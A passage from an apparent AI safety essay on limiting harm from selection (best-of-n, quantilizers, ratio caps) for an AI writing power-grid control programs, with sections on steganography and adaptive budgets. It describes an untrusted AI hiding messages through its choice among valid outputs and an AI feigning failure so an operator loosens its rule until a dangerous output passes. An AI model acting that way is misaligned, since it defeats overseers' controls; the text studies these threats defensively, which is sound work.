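- If very large errors are somewhat more common, as in the Laplace distribution, results level off.
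- If very large errors are much more common still, results eventually fall back to the average of the base distribution.

Even when errors follow a bell curve, best-of-n can do worse than a random choice if the errors are largest for the worst outputs. The three-class problem is an example.

They also tested a simple precaution. Using half the requests, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average and, if so, limited n to the value that had worked best. On the other half, this improved accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65.

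Given a random case where a limit helped and a random case where it didn't, the check would correctly identify the one where it helped 98 percent of the time. A standard measure of how often the reward model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones did about as well, at 97 percent. The spread of the highest scores, which can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct, reached only 36 percent, worse than guessing. Yano and colleagues' method uses more information than that spread, but an operator should still test any method without labels on some outputs of known quality.

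### Why answers found late are less reliable

Passing a check after many failures can be a warning sign. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each mathematics problem up to eight times and used a program to compare each final answer with a reference solution. Mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group a response came from.

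| When a response first passed | Accepted responses judged incorrect |
|---|---|
| Within the first 2 attempts | 28% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be due to chance, but the difference between 28 and 49 percent is unlikely to be. Two AI judges found the same trend but much lower rates, from 12 to 24 percent for one and from 7 to 13 percent for the other.

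The explanation is that late successes come mostly from harder problems. Let α be the chance that an attempt is correct, and ε the chance that an incorrect attempt passes. If every correct attempt passes, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

(1 − α) · ε / ( α + (1 − α) · ε ).

With ε at 5 percent, this share is 4.8 percent for a problem the model solves half the time, 49 percent for one it solves 5 percent of the time, and 83 percent for one it solves 1 percent of the time. For any one problem, a success on the eighth independent attempt is as reliable as a success on the first, but needing eight attempts suggests that α is low.

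Rao and colleagues also found that longer searches could produce worse training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of two tripled the number of pairs, but the trained model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 21.7 to 20.7. The difference is small, but the extra data brought no benefit.

The grid operator has more reason to inspect a program that passes only after thousands of rejections than one that passes at once. This is true even if the proof checker is perfect, as long as the specification leaves something out. When few programs do what the operator wants, most of those that pass may pass only because of that omission.

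### Harms too rare to affect the curve

All these studies measured errors that occurred often enough to count. They show that ordinary errors can make further selection harmful, and that whether this happens depends on the scores of the best-ranked outputs. They also show that developers can find a reasonable stopping point if they know the true quality of enough outputs.

These results don't show where a catastrophic output would rank. Wachi and colleagues' 714 requests produced 182,784 responses. By the rule of three, a kind of harm that appeared in none of them could still have a rate of about 1.6 in 100,000. For a million decisions and a tolerance of 1 percent, that rate leaves no budget for selection. Skywork's success at ranking common unsafe responses is also weak evidence about how it would rank much rarer ones, which may be harmful for different reasons.

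Gui and colleagues prove a general limit on what such tests can reveal. If two systems behave identically except on the top-scoring fraction δ of their outputs, their average rewards under best-of-n differ by at most n · δ times the range of possible rewards. This bound has the same form as the np bound. A problem confined to the top billionth of outputs therefore has almost no effect on the chance of a good result until n approaches a billion, and a curve measured up to some n cannot rule out a fall at a larger n.

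A harm may also be costly enough to outweigh the benefits of selection long before it shows up in a test. Suppose best-of-100 saves an extra £30 per decision, a blackout costs £10 billion and p is 10⁻¹⁰. If the harmful programs rank highest, selection raises the expected loss from blackouts from £1 to £100 per decision. But a test of a million decisions would have a 99 percent chance of containing no blackout, in which case it would show a gain of £30 million. Fitting HedgeTune or an early-stopping rule to those results would lead the operator to keep selecting. An operator can use these methods to find the n that gives the best measured results, but should use a smaller n if the cap from D/(Tp) requires it.

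## What can be done when the task needs more selection than safety allows?

A task is feasible under the guarantee only if it needs no more selection than safety allows:

t/s ≤ D/(Tp).

In the running example, with a base harm rate of 10⁻¹⁰, a million decisions and a tolerance of 1 percent, the right side is 100. If one accepted program in 100 saves enough money and the operator wants a 95 percent success rate, the left side is 95 and the task just fits within the budget. If only one program in 1,000 saves enough, the task needs a ratio cap of 950, which is 3.25 bits over the budget.

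A task that barely fits the budget needs an efficient selector. Best-of-100 also has a ratio cap of 100, but it finds a successful program only 63 percent of the time, so the operator would have to stop at the first success or use a quantilizer. To leave a margin for error, a careful operator would also use a low estimate of s and a high estimate of p.

### What a failed test means

The condition can also be written as T · t · p/s ≤ D, where the left side is the highest possible overall risk at the required success rate. For s = 0.001, this upper limit is 9.5 percent. The actual risk depends on how often harmful programs also succeed at the task. The table assumes the operator uses a selector that needs only the minimum cap of 950.

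| Harmful programs that save enough money | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0005% |
| 0.1%, the same as other programs | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.95% |
| All | 9.5% |

The operator could therefore go ahead if it had good evidence that no more than a tenth of harmful programs succeed. Such evidence is hard to get for a harm nobody has identified. There is also some reason to expect harmful programs to succeed often, since a program may save a lot of money because it shifts costs to the neighbouring grid.

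### Choosing selection by net benefit

Another approach drops the fixed tolerance and weighs the harm against the gains. By Taylor's cost theorem, a quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most k/q, where k is the limit for the base distribution. The operator can choose the q that maximizes

average score of the top fraction q − k/q.

Suppose the programs' savings follow a bell curve with a mean of £40 a minute and a standard deviation of £10. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, then k is £1 when a blackout costs £10 billion and a tenth of a penny when it costs £10 million. The last two columns of the table give the guaranteed net saving per decision in each case.

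| q | Ratio cap | Average saving | Limit on overall risk | Net, £10 billion blackout | Net, £10 million blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £40.0 | 0.01% | £39.0 | £40.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | £48.0 | 0.02% | £46.0 | £48.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | £54.0 | 0.05% | £49.0 | £54.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | £57.5 | 0.1% | £47.5 | £57.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | £66.7 | 1% | −£33.3 | £66.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | £73.7 | 10% | −£926 | £72.7 |
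| 0.0004 | 2,500 | £76.1 | 25% | −£2,424 | £73.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | £79.6 | 100% | −£9,920 | £69.6 |

For the expensive blackout, the best cap is about 5.5, far stricter than the 100 that a 1 percent tolerance allows. For the cheaper blackout, the best cap is about 2,600, which allows a 26 percent chance of a blackout over the period. Under this method, the higher cap is worth that risk because raising it from 100 to 2,600 adds more than £9 to the average saving and at most £2.50 to the expected loss.

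Net benefit only makes sense if harm and benefit are measured on the same scale. That is reasonable for repair bills but much harder for deaths. The people who would be harmed also may not be the ones who receive the savings. In addition, the calculation treats a tiny chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain small loss with the same average, and an operator that would go bankrupt after one blackout has good reason to treat them differently. A fixed tolerance avoids having to measure harm in the same units as benefit, though someone still has to choose the tolerance.

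*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) objects that we know neither the hidden cost function nor how much cost is too much. It suggests measuring how reliable the score is instead. Developers would test the score on examples held back from training and calculate an upper limit on its average error in ordinary situations. They would then choose the selector whose worst-case result is best across all true values compatible with that limit. If the limit is on the average distance between score and true value, this selector is a quantilizer, as Taylor had already shown. With a different measure of error, the best selector sometimes also avoids the very top of the ranking, where the score is most uncertain.

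This is an improvement where errors are common enough to measure, but for rare harms the rule of three limits what testing can show. After three million test programs without a blackout, p could still be as high as 10⁻⁶, so k could be as high as £10,000 if a blackout costs £10 billion. No selector in the table would then guarantee a net gain, and the operator should leave the system off. Gillen acknowledges that the method requires very high certainty to justify much optimization, and that people will be tempted to bypass it.

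### When imitation or full optimization is better

A quantilizer isn't always the best choice, even for someone who knows k. Its guarantee requires a limit on the benefits that the score omits, as Carey showed. Even with such a limit, the best q can be 1, which is plain imitation, if high-scoring actions are hardly better than average.

If instead hidden losses have a limit, C, but hidden benefits don't, Carey proves that the best choice is either imitation or full optimization. Imitation guarantees the average score minus k, where k now limits the average hidden loss after subtracting any hidden benefits. Full optimization guarantees the highest score minus C. Quantilization loses its advantage because the average may be acceptable only due to large hidden benefits in low-ranked actions. A quantilizer gives up those actions, so it could suffer the full loss C without getting the highest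 score. Suppose the best possible control program saves £100 and k is £1. Imitation guarantees £39 and full optimization guarantees £100 − C, so the operator should optimize fully only if no hidden loss can exceed £61, but a blackout costs far more than that.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a score that left out part of what the designer wanted:

| Game | What the agent got points for | What the full optimizer did |
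|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring of several hundred to several thousand human games. They beat the full optimizer in all three games, but they beat plain imitation by a wide margin only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in Video Pinball and the third game. The result is mixed, particularly since Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1 percent was about 38 runs in Hopper and only four games in Video Pinball.

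Later work on quantilizers has been mostly theoretical. Gillen's examples use artificial distributions. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. But an operator who can draw many outputs doesn't need to train one. They can draw 1,000 programs and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores. A particular program's chance of being picked is a tenth of its expected number of copies in the top ten. That is at most a tenth of its expected number among all 1,000 draws, or 100 times its chance of coming up in a single draw, so the ratio cap is 100.

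### Ways to make the task feasible

An operator who keeps the fixed tolerance has to change one of the other variables. With s = 0.001, T · t · p/s has to fall by a factor of 9.5. For each remedy, the table gives a change that would be enough.

| Remedy | Variable | A sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
| Better base model | s rises or p falls | s rises to 0.95% and p stays the same |
| Fuller specification | p falls | The check rejects 90% of harmful programs and no successful ones |
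| Fewer decisions | T falls | 105,000 decisions, with the same p for each |
| Smaller subtasks | s rises for each part | Three parts that each succeed 10% of the time |
| Lower target | s rises or t falls | The required saving falls from £71 to £63 |
| Abstention | t falls | Existing controls handle nine decisions in ten |
| Human choice | p falls if people recognize the harm | Reviewers veto 90% of harmful programs and no successful ones |

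**A better base model** helps only if it lowers p/s. Training a model to copy its own successful outputs may raise p and s by the same factor, which would not help. The operator can sometimes raise s without changing the model. A large battery on the grid, for example, might let ordinary programs save enough money. The operator would then have to estimate p again, since the battery could create new ways to fail.

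**A fuller specification** multiplies p/s by the share of harmful programs that still pass, divided by the share of successful programs that still pass. The bits that filtering uses cancel out. If a new rule rejects 90 percent of harmful programs and a fifth of the successful ones, p/s falls by a factor of 8, but the task remains infeasible.

The rule also has to describe the harm correctly. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes using simple, verified code to restrict a car's neural network to a formal set of driving rules. A car that follows these rules should cause a crash only if its sensors are wrong, provided other road users behave as the rules assume. A critic objected that real pedestrians don't behave that way. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, suggested stating such assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce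 them. Each assumption they remove may lower p, but p still includes the risk from assumptions they haven't noticed.

The operator can apply heavy selection to **fewer decisions**, choosing those where success matters most. If the operator uses a cap of 950 for 100,000 decisions and draws single programs for the other 900,000, the overall risk is at most 0.96 percent. This produces no more successes than a cap of 100 on every decision could, but it is worthwhile if a success on a cold winter evening is worth more than one on a mild spring night.

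**Smaller subtasks** reduce computing more reliably than they reduce bits of selection. Suppose a program has three parts, each of which succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the operator can test each part separately. Stopping at the first success for each part takes about 30 draws instead of 1,000. But selecting each part can make a harm up to 10 times as likely, and these caps multiply, so a harm that needs all three parts could still become up to 1,000 times as likely. If each harm comes from a single part, and the choice of one part doesn't make the others more dangerous, the limit on overall risk is 0.1 percent. The operator needs evidence about how the parts interact before relying on the 0.1 percent limit.

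**A lower target** can greatly reduce the selection needed while giving up little performance. On the bell curve above, one program in 1,000 saves at least £71 a minute, but nearly one in 100 saves at least £63. The operator has to accept any program that reaches the lower figure, because ranking the passing programs would use more bits. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a related idea to language models with a method that maximizes one objective and requires the others only to reach a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimization, and the maximized objective still needs a cap.

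Setting a performance threshold doesn't by itself limit how a system reaches it. MIRI notes that the system might build another system that maximizes. A quantilizer avoids this if handing the task to a maximizer is rare enough in its base distribution.

**Abstention** replaces a poor result with a safe one. If the operator draws up to 100 programs and returns to the existing controls when none succeeds, a new program runs in about 9.5 percent of decisions and the overall risk is at most 0.95 percent. Consensus sampling relies on the same kind of fallback, as does the imitator that asks for help in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. Abstention works only if the existing controls are safe and nobody keeps rerunning the search until it returns something.

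### Human choice is also selection

An operator might have the AI offer a few candidates and let an engineer choose. If the engineer notices a problem that the specification omits, the review works like an extra check. Otherwise, the engineer's choice uses bits of the optimization budget, just as selecting by score does. Choosing one of eight candidates uses up to 3 bits.

As with best-of-n, this limit holds however the engineer chooses, even if their judgement is bad or a harmful program comes with a very persuasive description.

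But an AI that ranks the candidates first has already used part of the budget. Suppose it draws 1,000 programs and shows the engineer the best ten. Picking one of the ten at random gives a ratio cap of 100, but letting the engineer choose raises the cap to 1,000, because the engineer might always prefer the kind of program that causes harm. A safe count includes every program the AI drew, even those the engineer never saw and those from earlier batches that the engineer sent back.

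To lower p, human review also has to catch the relevant harms. The operator could test this by planting programs with known faults among the candidates. Good results would be evidence that reviewers catch faults of that kind, and weaker evidence that they catch ones the testers didn't think of.

### Narrowing the choice among valid outputs

In October 2024, in a comment on the post about self-driving cars, Dalrymple proposed a different way to restrict selection. The discussion concerned steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking outputs. An untrusted AI could pass a message to people or to insecure computers through its choice among valid answers. Dalrymple suggested leaving it as little choice as possible, starting with the simplest case:

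1. **Demand a unique answer.** If only one output provably meets the specification, the AI has no choice through which to send a message.
2. **Normalize equivalent answers.** If several outputs differ only in form, software converts them all to one standard version. A program that lists ten settings in any order has about 3.6 million versions, enough to carry 21.8 bits, and sorting the list removes them.
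3. **Allow only queries.** If normalizing is too hard, the solution stays inside a sealed system. Users can ask it questions such as what to do next, but they must prove that equivalent solutions would give the same answer.
4. **Bound the number of distinct behaviours.** Most real problems have many valid solutions that behave differently. The logarithm of their number limits how much information the choice can carry. Dalrymple wanted a very low limit and wrote that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay".
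5. **Bound the KL divergence from a central distribution.** Where there are too many valid behaviours to meet that limit, the system samples from them using certified randomness. The aim is to keep its behaviour close to an average of all correct behaviours. Dalrymple suggested training it with GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to sample varied solutions instead of searching for the single best one.

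The first step can backfire if the operator makes the answer unique by asking for the program that provably saves the most. This prevents hidden messages, but it is also the strongest possible selection by savings. In the ten-program example, it returns the harmful program every time. A rule unrelated to savings, such as taking the first valid program in a random order, would make the answer unique without this selection.

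Limiting the number of behaviours doesn't guarantee a low harm rate either. Two bits a day allow a choice among four behaviours. If one of the four causes a blackout, a uniform draw has a harm rate of 25 percent, and an adversarial choice raises it to 100 percent. The limit is more useful against plans that need a long message. Over the million minutes of the running example, the AI could send about 1,400 bits at 2 bits a day, compared with 6.64 million if every decision had the same cap of 100.

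The last step is the least developed. Dalrymple said that he hadn't worked out the details and only hoped to derive a sound bound, or a statistical estimate, of the KL divergence. Even a proven bound would limit harm only loosely. If a harmful behaviour has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in the central distribution, a limit of 2 bits a day still allows a selector to produce it on about 7 percent of days, so the operator would also need a ratio cap.

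According to a reply to the proposal, removing the last traces of freedom usually multiplies the running time by something like log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining leakage, so eliminating the leak entirely would take forever. The reply described keeping the leak below about a bit per sentence as practical. A thousand sentences could then carry 1,000 bits, so the method might rule out a leak of a gigabyte but not a short message. If log(1/ε) is the right multiplier, though, cutting the leak from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth only doubles the running time. Whether such a low leak is practical depends on how long the sampling takes to begin with, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

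## Should the budget change with evidence from deployment?

If a task needs more selection than D/(Tp) allows, a period of use without harm can sometimes justify a larger budget. A few days can be enough when the harm is frequent and mild. This almost never works for a rare catastrophe, because a system far more dangerous than the operator tolerates would usually have gone just as long without causing one.

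*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) raised the open question of when a quantilizing agent could adapt its threshold as it interacts with its environment. Part of the answer follows from how quickly harm can grow as selection becomes stronger.

### What one more bit can do

Suppose a quantilizer samples from the top fraction q, and the operator halves q without changing the base distribution or the ranking. Every output in the new top fraction was already in the old one, and its probability doubles, so the harm rate can at most double.

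Best-of-n has the same limit. We can think of best-of-2n as two rounds of best-of-n, followed by a choice between the two winners. It can return a harmful output only if at least one winner is harmful. If best-of-n has a harm rate of h, the harm rate of best-of-2n is at most

1 − (1 − h)² ≤ 2h.

In the ten-program example, halving q from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the chance of harm from 10 to 20 percent, and going from best-of-10 to best-of-20 raises it from 9.6 to 18.2 percent.

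If the operator has measured an upper limit on the probability of harm at the present budget, the limit for a slightly larger budget is therefore twice as high for each added bit. This holds only while the ranking stays the same. If engineers retrain the scoring model, programs that used to rank low may move to the top, and the record contains no evidence about them. The result also covers only harms that a single output can cause. For a harm that needs ten outputs, one more bit per decision could make it 1,024 times as likely.

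The same reasoning applies to tightening the budget. Removing one bit is certain to lower only the guaranteed limit on the harm rate, r · p. The harm rate itself falls by half at best, and could rise if the harmful outputs rank just below the old threshold.

### What a harmless record permits

If N decisions at the present cap cause no harm, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the harm rate at that cap is below about 3/N. The tolerable harm rate in the running example is 10⁻⁸ per decision, so supporting it directly would take 3 × 10⁸ harmless decisions. That is 300 times the number planned for the whole period of use, or about 570 years' worth at one decision a minute. Justifying a doubled cap would take twice as many.

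Deployment would need 300 million decisions, a hundredth of the 30 billion base trials needed to justify best-of-100, because it tests the selected outputs directly. That is still far more than the planned million. Even if all of those were harmless, they would only show that the harm rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶.

If p is 10⁻⁹ and harmful programs rank highest, a system ten times as dangerous as the operator tolerates would have about a 90 percent chance of such a record.

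When the harm is mild, deployment can quickly provide enough evidence to raise the cap. Suppose a bad program makes the lights flicker, and the operator tolerates this once in 1,000 decisions. Then 3,000 harmless decisions, or about two days of use, support the present cap, and 6,000 support doubling it.

Near misses may offer some evidence about catastrophes, though some harms come without warning. If one near miss in 1,000 turned into a blackout, a blackout rate of 10⁻⁸ would correspond to a near-miss rate of 10⁻⁵. The operator could support that near-miss rate with 300,000 decisions free of near misses, or about seven months of use. But this requires knowing the one-in-1,000 ratio, and heavier selection might change it. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe the link between such indicators and accidents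 as a major concern for self-driving cars.

### Why repeated looks need stronger bounds

A 95 percent bound is wrong at most 5 percent of the time if the operator calculates it once, after a preset number of decisions. An operator who keeps checking and acts on the first favourable result has many more chances to be wrong.

Suppose the operator requires 3,000 consecutive decisions without a flicker before loosening the budget, and restarts the count after each flicker. A system that causes two flickers per 1,000 decisions, twice the tolerated rate, would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing on any one attempt. With unlimited restarts, it would pass after about 140 days on average and have a 92 percent chance of passing within a year.

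In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove that a general version of this problem arises in systems that return a set of possible answers and adjust its size as labelled data arrive. If the safety margins are designed for a fixed amount of data and the updating never stops, the risk will almost surely exceed its limit infinitely often. They derive a wider margin that holds at every sample size at once, and show that no margin with this guarantee can shrink at a faster rate.

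The wider margin makes users wait longer before they can use anything but the safest setting. At 95 percent confidence, the formula permits only that setting until users have about 7,200 labelled results for a tolerated rate of one in 1,000, or about 720 million for a rate of 10⁻⁸.

Another approach treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the gambler bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. Here the hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least θ, the tolerated rate. The operator starts with an imaginary £1 and chooses a stake g before each decision, between 0 and 1/(1 − θ). The operator's wealth is then multiplied by

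- 1 + g · θ if the decision is harmless, and
- 1 − g · (1 − θ) if it causes harm.

If the harm rate really is θ or more, the operator can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of *ever* reaching £20 is then at most 5 percent. The operator can therefore check after every decision and conclude that the rate is below θ as soon as the wealth reaches £20. For θ = 1/1,000:

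| Stake | Harmless decisions needed | Effect of one flicker |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 2,995 | Wealth falls to zero and never recovers |
| Half the maximum | 5,987 | Wealth halves, which takes about 1,385 more decisions to make up |

The maximum stake reproduces the rule of three. The smaller stake takes twice as long but still allows the system to pass after an occasional flicker. With either stake, the system that flickers at twice the tolerated rate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing. If the operator restarts the count instead, that system has a 92 percent chance of passing within a year.

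Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, run one such bet for every possible setting of a system. They start at the safest setting and move to a looser one only if every safer setting has passed. With a probability the user chooses, the setting is never too loose. Their proof assumes that a looser setting is never safer. Selection can violate this assumption because stronger selection sometimes reduces harm. An operator can still bet on the harm rate at the current cap and use the doubling result to extend the answer to a cap one bit higher.

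Xu and colleagues also cover the case where checking every outcome is impractical. The operator inspects decisions at random and gives more weight to harms found in decisions that were less likely to be inspected. If the operator inspects one decision in ten, chosen uniformly, and finds no harm, reaching the same conclusion takes ten times as long and just as many inspections. To need fewer inspections, the operator has to inspect the more informative decisions more often.

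If the operator fixes the dates of the checks in advance, a method designed for that schedule may need less data than one that allows checks at any time, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes. The paper also warns that acting once a Bayesian probability passes 95 percent doesn't by itself control the error rate when checks are repeated.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean record can justify more if the operator had good reasons for confidence at the start. Bayesian inference expresses that initial confidence as a "prior", which assigns probabilities to the possible harm rates, and updates it with the record. But engineers can rarely defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs and use the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

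This caution can greatly increase the number of failure-free uses required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many are needed to support a 99 percent chance that the software's next 46 uses will also succeed. If every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, 4,602 are enough. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this same prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, 46,861 are needed.

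Strong prior beliefs can also reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation for a target of at most one death per 100 million miles. A standard analysis requires 275 million fatality-free miles for 95 percent confidence that the cars meet the target, but an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that they are a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million.

Their own method requires a single prior belief, the probability that the system can never cause the harm. It combines this with the amount of harmless use so far to calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds the tolerance. The table gives the prior belief required for each horizon.

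| Future use as a multiple of past harmless use | Prior belief needed for a 5% tolerance | Prior belief needed for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

If the grid operator runs a pilot of 10,000 decisions and then wants to make a million more, the multiple is 100. To meet the 1 percent tolerance, the operator has to be about 99 percent sure beforehand, so the pilot contributes almost nothing. After half a million harmless decisions, being 96 percent sure beforehand is enough for the next half million.

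*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar case for aircraft. Regulators can't obtain evidence for the whole life of a new model, but they can ask for enough confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, then use that experience to support the next six. Passengers on the early flights bear the risk while the evidence is weakest.

The doubling result lets this method account for selection. One decision with best-of-2n is at most as risky as two with best-of-n, so each extra bit of selection halves the horizon. If an operator has made 100,000 harmless decisions with best-of-10 and has a horizon of five times that, the operator could make 500,000 more decisions with best-of-10, 250,000 with best-of-20, or 50,000 with best-of-100.

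The belief that the system can never cause the harm is hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues find it plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for fixed obstacles, but not generally for control by machine learning. For an AI that can write almost any program, the belief is true only if the check rules out the harm completely. They also consider a weaker belief, that the harm rate is below some small figure, but then the method's predicted rate never falls below that figure, however long the system runs without causing the harm.

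A single mishap reduces the horizon to zero. An unbroken record can also mislead if outcomes are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that additional successes can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence unless the system may be free of faults. A long run of successes could mean that each outcome tends to repeat the last, in which case thousands of successes may provide little more evidence than one.

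### A rule for adjusting the cap

The following rule lets the cap move during use while keeping the total tolerance fixed.

```
Fix before use:
    D      tolerated harm for the whole period
    p      cautious upper limit on the base harm rate
    r      starting ratio cap
    r_max  highest cap allowed at any time
    dates of the reviews
    spent = 0

Before each decision:
    if spent + r*p > D:
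        use the existing controls
    else:
        spent = spent + r*p
        select a program under ratio cap r

After a near miss:
    r = max(1, r/10)

After an uncaught harm, or a change in the model, check or inputs:
    use the existing controls until people approve a new p
    do not reset spent

At each review, if nothing went wrong since the last one:
    r = min(2*r, r_max, (D - spent) / (p * decisions left))
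    if r < 1, use the existing controls
```

Each decision adds at most r · p to the total risk, so the total stays within D no matter when the operator tightens or loosens the budget, as long as p remains a true upper limit. Privacy researchers use similar accounting tools called filters and odometers.

Decisions that turn out harmless still use up their share of the risk budget. Suppose the operator uses a cap of 100 for the first half of the million decisions, sees no blackout, and moves to 200 for the second half. This raises the limit on overall risk, as judged at the start, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

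For example, suppose the operator starts with a cap of 50, sets r_max to 100, and holds a review every 200,000 decisions. A near miss occurs halfway through the third period.

| Period | Cap | Tolerance spent by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.30% |
| 3 | 100, then 10 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.43% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.47% |

The cap could rise after the first period because the operator had started below the limit. The clean record didn't lower p, which would normally take evidence from elsewhere, such as a fuller specification or a large simulation. An estimate from data can also be wrong, so the operator should reserve part of the tolerance for that error. Reserving 0.5 percent, for instance, leaves 0.5 percent for selection and raises the bound from a clean record from 3/N to about 5.3/N.

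The tenfold cut after a near miss is a judgement call, and a cut may not be enough after an actual blackout. One blackout in a million decisions suggests a harm rate of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the tolerated rate. Cutting the budget from 6.64 bits to zero would reduce that rate a hundredfold at best, so the rule is to stop the system instead.

The rule also needs good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that omit the type of each failure, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. Interventions are especially hard to classify. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Someone has to work out from the data what would have happened otherwise. The grid operator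 faces the same task whenever an engineer overrides a program.

### Adaptive KL control

Language-model developers have adjusted selection during training for years, but not in response to evidence from deployment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained models with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Runs with the same penalty coefficient sometimes ended with very different divergences, which made them hard to compare, so the researchers chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the coefficient.

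At each update, the controller calculates the percentage by which the current divergence is above or below the target, limits it to 20 percent either way, and changes the penalty by a tenth of that percentage. If the target is 8 nats, the penalty rises by 2 percent when the divergence is 10 nats and falls by 2 percent when it is 4 nats.

A safety budget is a ceiling, so staying far below it is fine. This controller instead treats the unused part as an error and weakens the penalty until the model diverges further. The target also isn't derived from a tolerated level of harm. If p were 10⁻¹⁰, a divergence of 8 nats would permit a harm rate of up to 38 percent.

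Later developers set their limits from experience. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because such runs had tended to produce repetitive text that exploited flaws in the score. Adaptive control can also be unstable. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to fall partway through training because the model had moved so far from the original that the penalty outweighed the reward.

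### When old evidence stops counting

**Delayed harms** make a deployment record look safer than it is. A decision should count as harmless only once any harm from it would have appeared. The operator's million decisions take just under two years, so they provide no evidence about transformers that fail after two years of overheating. Near-miss measures such as transformer temperature can give earlier warning, but only of delayed harms that someone has anticipated.

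**Changed inputs** make a deployment record less informative, by an amount that is hard to judge. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and is about to drive in summer. Their assessor is 80 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90 percent sure that summer is no worse than winter.

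After 200 harmless summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 harmless winter scenarios raises this figure only to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add little because the result depends on the belief that summer is no worse than winter. Using summer scenarios as evidence about winter would require the belief that winter is no worse than summer, which would be hard to defend.

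**Model updates** can make old evidence irrelevant, since a new model has its own base distribution. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a record from earlier versions still counts if developers can convincingly show that the changes didn't reduce safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work. A new scoring model is less disruptive, because r · p limits harm under any ranking, but developers can no longer use the doubling result to extrapolate from the existing record.

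Repairs are updates too, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe an older result that restarting the count of successes after a repair is less cautious than it seems. In their example, approval requires 4,602 successes. Suppose the software fails on its 1,000th use. An assessor who restarts the count would approve it after 5,602 uses in total. One who keeps the whole record and assumes that the repair changed nothing would require 9,229. With some partly specified priors, no number of later successes would be enough.

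### Loosening when the system fails to deliver

The most dangerous adaptive rule raises the cap whenever the system doesn't produce a good enough answer. A failure may mean the task needs more selection, but it tells us nothing new about whether more selection is safe. If the rule doubles the cap after each failure, ten failures permit 1,024 times as much selection.

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer proposes letting an untrustworthy AI return only outputs that obey a random rule, which the operator can loosen if no answer arrives. He describes how an AI trying to return a dangerous output could exploit this by claiming to have found nothing, even when a safe answer exists, until the rule is loose enough to let a dangerous one through. The operator's safety limit would then depend on the AI's behaviour.

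The problem can arise without deception. Rao and colleagues found that answers that pass only after many failures tend to be less reliable. A rule that loosens the budget after failure therefore applies the most selection where passing the check is the weakest evidence of quality.

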